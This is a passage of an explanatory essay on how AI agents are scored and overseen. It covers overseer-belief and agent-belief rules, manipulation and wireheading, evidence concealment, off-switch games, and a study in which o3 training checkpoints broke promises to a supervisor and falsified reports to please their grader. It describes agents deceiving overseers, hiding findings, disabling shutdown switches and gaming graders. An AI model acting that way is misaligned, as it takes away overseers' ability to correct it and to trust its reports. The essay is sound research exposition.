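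Farquhar and colleagues, who discuss this work, would still use foresight scores for future superhuman systems and address misleading single answers in other ways, such as giving raters better tools. They worry that hindsight scores reward multi-step plans that no human understands. The shopping chatbot had little opportunity to use such plans, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

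With simulated hindsight, a score can also rest on $P_A$ before anything has happened. In the urgent crossing, a simulator built on the agent's beliefs would show the truck getting across in 95 of 100 runs. An overseer who scored those runs would favor the bridge, even though they expect it to collapse.

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator are harmless in one respect, because the chatbot can't influence them and so has no reason to distort them. But training will still build those errors into the agent's behavior. If far fewer than 95 in 100 such bridges hold, grading simulated crossings would never reveal the mistake, whereas grading real ones would, though some trucks would be lost. The overseer could instead follow the trusted-belief rule by choosing an outside simulator with a good record on old bridges.

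## What each rule gives the agent reason to do

So far, the agent has mostly chosen between a bridge and a ferry. A capable agent could choose from thousands of plans, including some that change what the overseer believes or make the agent harder to stop. The three rules give it different reasons to use such plans.

### Plans that score well by mistake

Suppose an agent is choosing among 1,000 plans that are all really worth 0. Each plan's rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the ratings fall between −1 and 1. The highest rating will still be about 3.2 on average, so the agent picks that plan, expects 3.2 and gets 0. If better beliefs cut the standard deviation to 0.3, the top plan looks worth only about 1. Searching more plans increases the overestimate. With a million plans, the top rating would be about 4.9 with the original error and 1.5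 with the smaller one.

Searching is still worthwhile if the plans differ in true value. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the top-rated plan is worth 2.3 on average with the larger errors, though its average rating is 4.6. With the smaller errors, it is worth 3.1 on average and rated 3.4. Someone who knows how large the errors are can correct for them, and this can change which plan looks best. For example, a familiar plan rated 3, with an error standard deviation of 0.3, is worth 2.75 on average, while a strange plan rated 4, with an error standard deviation of 1, is worth only 2.

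Under the agent-belief rule, the errors are in the agent's own probabilities or its estimate of $U_H$. The agent can discount its ratings, but it doesn't know which ones are wrong. Under the overseer-belief rule, the agent may know exactly where the overseer is wrong. If the overseer rates a plan at 10 and the agent knows it will leave them 20 worse off, the rule still favors the plan, unless the overseer would have approved a policy of skipping plans the agent knows to be bad. The trusted-belief rule can remove such errors, but a search will then favor plans that rely on whatever expertise the overseer most overrates.

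Demski discusses an extreme version, known as siren worlds, in *The Pointers Problem*. Even an agent with a perfect model of human judgment would look for outcomes that seem good to people, and those outcomes may not be good. People can inspect only a small part of any possible future, so a search can find futures that are attractive only in the parts people would inspect. Armstrong has suggested that every bad plan has some flaw that people would reject it for if the flaw were explained to them. If so, AI systems could expose the flaw by debating the plan in front of a human judge. A commenter was pessimistic, because people might need long philosophical reflection to notice what is wrong with a plan.

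### Changing the overseer's mind

An agent can also raise a plan's score by changing the overseer's beliefs. If the agent persuades the overseer that the probability of the bridge being sound is 0.99 rather than 0.9, the value the overseer puts on crossing rises from 7 to 9.7. If the score uses the overseer's later beliefs, the agent gains 2.7 from this persuasion, whether or not the bridge is sound.

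If the score is based on the overseer's earlier beliefs, talking to the overseer doesn't raise it by itself, but the overseer can still learn. Before any conversation, they can score a policy of truthfully reporting the strain sensor's readings at 9.0. They would score a policy of saying whatever makes them confident at 7.0, because they would cross every time. Truthful reporting is therefore the better policy by their earlier beliefs, whereas their later beliefs might be a product of the agent's reassurance.

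Under the agent-belief rule, the agent has no score to raise, but it still has reason to persuade an overseer who can veto its plans. In the urgent crossing, for example, the agent expects to gain 4.5 by taking the bridge. If deceiving the overseer would get their consent, and their dislike of being deceived counts for less than 4.5, the agent has reason to deceive them for what it believes is their benefit. Under the trusted-belief rule, the agent could get the same 4.5 by making itself look more trustworthy, if the rule uses the overseer's later trust.

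Demski distinguishes several forms of wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the source of its reward or goals. In what he calls the easy problem, the agent takes control of its own reward, for example by entering a 10 in the delivery log while the truck is still on the wrong bank. The remedy is to have the agent compare plans using its current utility function, which assigns no value to a false entry.

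In the hard problem, the agent tampers with people instead. An agent that serves whatever the overseer turns out to value could persuade that overseer to be happy with leaving the truck where it is. This can happen even if the agent has learned human values correctly, because those values can change.

Under one proposal, the agent serves only the overseer as they are at each moment, or were a moment earlier. The agent then gains nothing by changing the overseer's future values, but its goals shift whenever the overseer's do. Under another, the agent serves the overseer as they were when they switched it on. Its goals are then more stable, but it might manipulate the overseer's later self, or stop them from shutting it down, if their earlier self would have endorsed this.

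Demski also considers a very hard problem, in which nobody can rule out manipulation. The best proposal he has seen, which he thinks came from Armstrong, is for the agent to plan as if its manipulation had no effect. But he doubts that anyone knows how to tell manipulative influences from harmless ones. The agent's predictions could also become absurd. For example, if Ben and Sally would react alike to the same message, an agent told to treat only Sally as immune would plan for them to react differently.

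### Finding evidence and showing it

A Bayesian never expects to lose by looking at free information, since they can always ignore it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) states this for any set of choices $x$ and any information $I$:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[U\big(\arg\max_x \mathbb{E}[U(x)\mid I]\big)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[U(x)].$$

The expectations are the reasoner's own, so how much a piece of information is worth depends on whose beliefs the agent uses. Suppose the agent's 0.2 comes from a low prior rather than a warning, and the strain sensor hasn't been read yet:

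| Whose beliefs set the value | Who picks the route | Value without the sensor | Value with the sensor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer's | The overseer | 7.00 | 9.03 | 2.03 |
| The agent's | The agent | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| The agent's | The overseer | −14.00 | 3.25 | 17.25 |

Under the agent-belief rule, the agent has no reason to read the sensor, because it would take the ferry whatever the reading. Under the overseer-belief rule, it would give up to 2.03 for the reading. An agent that judges by its own beliefs but has to leave the choice to the overseer values the reading far more than either, because it expects a warning to keep the truck off the bridge.

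Che and Kartik (2009) worked out this effect in general in *Opinions as Incentives*. They studied a decision maker and an adviser who want the same thing but start from different priors. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence, and can hide what they find but can't falsify it.

For example, suppose the overseer has to decide how heavily to load the truck. The best load is exactly what the bridge can carry, and the loss is the square of the difference in tonnes. The overseer expects the bridge to carry 10 tonnes and the agent expects 12, both with a standard deviation of 1. A test would measure the capacity with an error of the same size, so each of them would settle halfway between their own prior and the reading. If everyone sees the reading, the agent's gain from the test is

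$$\underbrace{\sigma_0^2 - \tilde{\sigma}^2}_{\text{less uncertainty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mu^2 - (1-\rho)^2\mu^2}_{\text{persuasion}}.$$

Here $\sigma_0^2$ and $\tilde{\sigma}^2$ are the variances before and after the test (1 and 0.5), $\mu$ is the difference of opinion (2), and $\rho$ is the weight on the reading (0.5). The gain is 0.5 + 4 − 1 = 3.5. An agent that expected 10 tonnes, like the overseer, would gain only 0.5. An agent that shared the overseer's prior but always wanted 2 tonnes more than the best load would also gain only 0.5, because it wouldn't expect the test to bring the overseer closer to its view. The persuasion motive therefore comes from a difference in beliefs, not values alone.

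The disadvantage is that the agent may hide what it finds. If the reading is 9 tonnes, the overseer would load 9.5, while the agent now thinks 10.5 is best. If the agent says nothing, the load stays at 10, which the agent prefers to 9.5. An overseer who expects this will take silence as a sign of a low reading and load less than 10. That gives the agent another reason to look for evidence it can show the overseer.

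Che and Kartik proved that advisers whose opinions differ more from the decision maker's search harder for evidence but reveal less of what they find. They also proved that a decision maker does best with an adviser who disagrees at least slightly. This benefit disappears if the adviser makes the decision. It also disappears under the overseer-belief rule, because the agent then values the test as the overseer would. An overseer gets the extra effort only from an agent that judges by its own beliefs but has to persuade the overseer. The result also requires that the adviser can't fake evidence, which is a strong assumption about an AI that writes reports only it can check.

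Kartik and colleagues, whose theorem about better evidence came up in connection with scoring, explain why both sides can welcome the same test. In the loading example, their formula for what person $i$ expects person $j$'s later estimate to be is

$$\mathbb{E}_i[m_j'] = (1-\alpha)\,m_j + \alpha\, m_i,$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the two current estimates and $\alpha$ is the weight on the reading. The agent expects the test to bring the overseer up to 11 tonnes on average, and the overseer expects it to bring the agent down to 11.

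An agent can also influence the overseer by choosing which test to run. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyzes this kind of influence. Suppose another sensor warns at every bridge about to collapse, but also at 40% of sound ones. The overseer would take the ferry after a warning from either sensor. By the agent's beliefs, giving the overseer the new sensor is worth 4.72, compared with 3.25 for the old one. By the overseer's beliefs, the new sensor is worth 7.24 and the old one 9.03. An agent that used its own beliefs would therefore install the sensor the overseer considers worse, and could do so without making any false reports. If a perfect sensor were available, the agent and the overseer would both prefer it, because their priors no longer matter after a perfect reading.

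### The off-switch game

An overseer who can't rule out errors or manipulation will want to be able to stop the agent. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would allow this. Their robot serves a human's values without knowing exactly what they are, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off, where being off has a value of 0.

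Suppose the agent thinks a plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the overseer makes the wrong decision at rate $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 10 \times e = 6 - 10e.$$

| Agent's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | The agent waits if the error rate is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
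| 0.60 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0 |

In this example, the agent waits as long as it thinks the overseer is no more likely to make a mistake than it would be by going ahead. Waiting for an overseer who never errs is always worthwhile. Waiting helps because the agent learns something about the plan from the overseer's decision. If the switch could only be tripped at random by lightning, the agent would learn nothing from it, and would never do better by waiting than by choosing the better option between acting and switching off.

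Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who often makes mistakes when little is at stake but seldom when a lot is. If the agent's belief about the plan's value $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the plan's value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The agent is more willing to wait when it is uncertain, and less willing when the human's decisions have little to do with the plan's value.

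Sometimes an agent should not wait, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore requires shutdown only in specified circumstances. It also drops the common requirement that an agent never try to bring about its own shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe might do well to encourage shutdown.

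Keeping the agent permanently unsure of itself would make it less useful, especially when it has many options. Uncertainty also shrinks as the agent learns. An agent whose confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.95 will stop waiting for an overseer who errs 10% of the time. If it can learn from sources other than the overseer, it may also have reason to disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. The game is good evidence that uncertainty about values can make an agent accept correction, but not that the agent will continue to accept it.

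### Obedience when the agent has missed something

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), from the same Berkeley group, studies orders instead of a switch. A person gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot infers the person's values from them and then obeys or does something else. The paper proves that unless the person is perfectly rational, the best robot sometimes disobeys and serves the person's values better by doing so. If the robot's model is right, it eventually follows an order only when the order is the best available action.

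They then gave simulated robots wrong models of which features the person cared about. A robot that considered features the person didn't care about was more obedient than it should have been, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot that lacked features the person did care about was too disobedient, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, if an agent knows about speed and cost but not noise, an order to take the long way around a village will look like a mistake. An ontology mismatch can therefore make an agent overrule people when it has misunderstood them.

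As a partial remedy, the robot can obey for a trial period and check how often its own model would have led it to follow each order if that order had been the first. One way of estimating values makes the robot follow nearly every sensible first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that its model is missing something and that it should keep obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when its model lacked relevant features, and just as well when it didn't. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but should err on the side of obedience for now, which is reasonable because designers can't list the features they have forgotten.

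### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption but kept a common prior and shared payoffs. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

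| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should approve only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, for an average of 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person can be better off with an assistant that sometimes bypasses them.

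Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision. When neither side does, giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less often, and so can letting the assistant send a few more messages. But if the assistant can tell the person everything it has seen, always waiting is again among the best policies. In the example, reporting the type of code and then waiting averages 2. An overseer who wants both good results and a working switch should therefore have the agent report what it knows before it acts.

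This remedy is less reliable if the person doesn't draw the right conclusions. Garber and colleagues considered a person who infers nothing from the assistant's decision to wait. Giving such a person more information can make the results worse, so the assistant may prefer to keep them less informed. If the person and the assistant start from different priors, as in the urgent crossing, they may still disagree about whether to go ahead even after the assistant reports all the evidence.

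### Whether the overseer-belief rule accepts correction

In the off-switch game, the robot judges by its own beliefs. Suppose the overseer gives the plan a 0.6 chance of being good, expects to make the wrong decision 10% of the time, and has no special trust in the agent. By the overseer's beliefs, waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 2, so an agent following the overseer-belief rule waits. An agent that follows the agent-belief rule and gives the plan a 0.95 chance of being good values waiting at 8.5 and acting at 9, so it bypasses the overseer.

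In *Policy Alignment*, Demski claimed an advantage for agents that judge plans by human beliefs. Such an agent can stop even if it thinks its plan is good, because people would want it to stop on principle. An agent that pursues human values using its own beliefs can always resist people if it is confident that they oppose a good plan irrationally.

Demski also noted that the rule doesn't guarantee correction. An overseer who expected to decide wrongly half the time would value waiting at only 1, and the agent would act without them. The agent could also misjudge $P_H$. Demski's proposal has it separate the overseer's real beliefs from their irrational ones, so it might dismiss a press of the switch as irrational. He suggested biasing the agent toward accepting correction, so that it would need a lot of evidence before concluding that people didn't want it to accept correction.

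*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) goes further and argues that a shutdown button should work even if the designers made serious errors in specifying the prior or reward function. It recommends a small, simple module whose code people can verify and that the agent has no reason to remove. Such a module would protect the overseer under any of the rules. Under the trusted-belief rule, the overseer can also refuse to use the agent's beliefs about whether to shut it down, even if they trust its beliefs about bridges.

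It is also hard to decide when the overseer-belief rule should read $P_H$. If the agent uses the overseer's beliefs from the day they switched it on, it has no reason to talk them into higher scores, but it might resist them if they later change their mind for good reasons. If it uses their current beliefs, it will stop when they want it to, but it can gain by changing what they want. An overseer could try to get both benefits by deciding at the start that the agent should obey their later self unless the agent has manipulated them. The agent would then need to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, which Demski doubted anyone could do.

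### Whether trained models follow their graders

All of this assumes that the agent pursues the goal its designers intended. Training might instead produce an agent that aims to please its grader, just as it might produce a reporter that simulates a human.

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave language models false beliefs about what their grader rewards and checked whether the models' behavior changed to match. They trained each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers rather than stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve the stated preferences or recognize a test.

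When the researchers described only one party's wishes, models often assumed the others wanted the same thing. So the researchers made two copies of each model and gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. If both copies favor the grader's choice, the model is following the grader.

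They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or invented EU laws. The models' preferences changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

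A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
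| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a clear example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leaders forbid breaking promises. It also reasoned that the grader would fail it if the tests failed. It then made the promise and broke it. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. In one style of coding task, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, another developer's model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

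This is good evidence that training can make a model follow what it thinks its grader wants, even when it knows that its developers want something else. But the evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on some of them. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in other ways, although the researchers checked several alternative explanations and found none that accounted for the trend.

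The study bears on how an overseer could put any of the rules into practice, but it doesn't show whether a model would use $P_H$ or $P_A$ to predict what a plan will do, because it set one party's wishes against another's. If a model follows its grader, scoring plans by $P_H$ will lead it to choose plans that do well under $P_H$ only while it expects to be graded that way. The late checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an overseer who tested it while it held that belief would have seen little sign of the problem.
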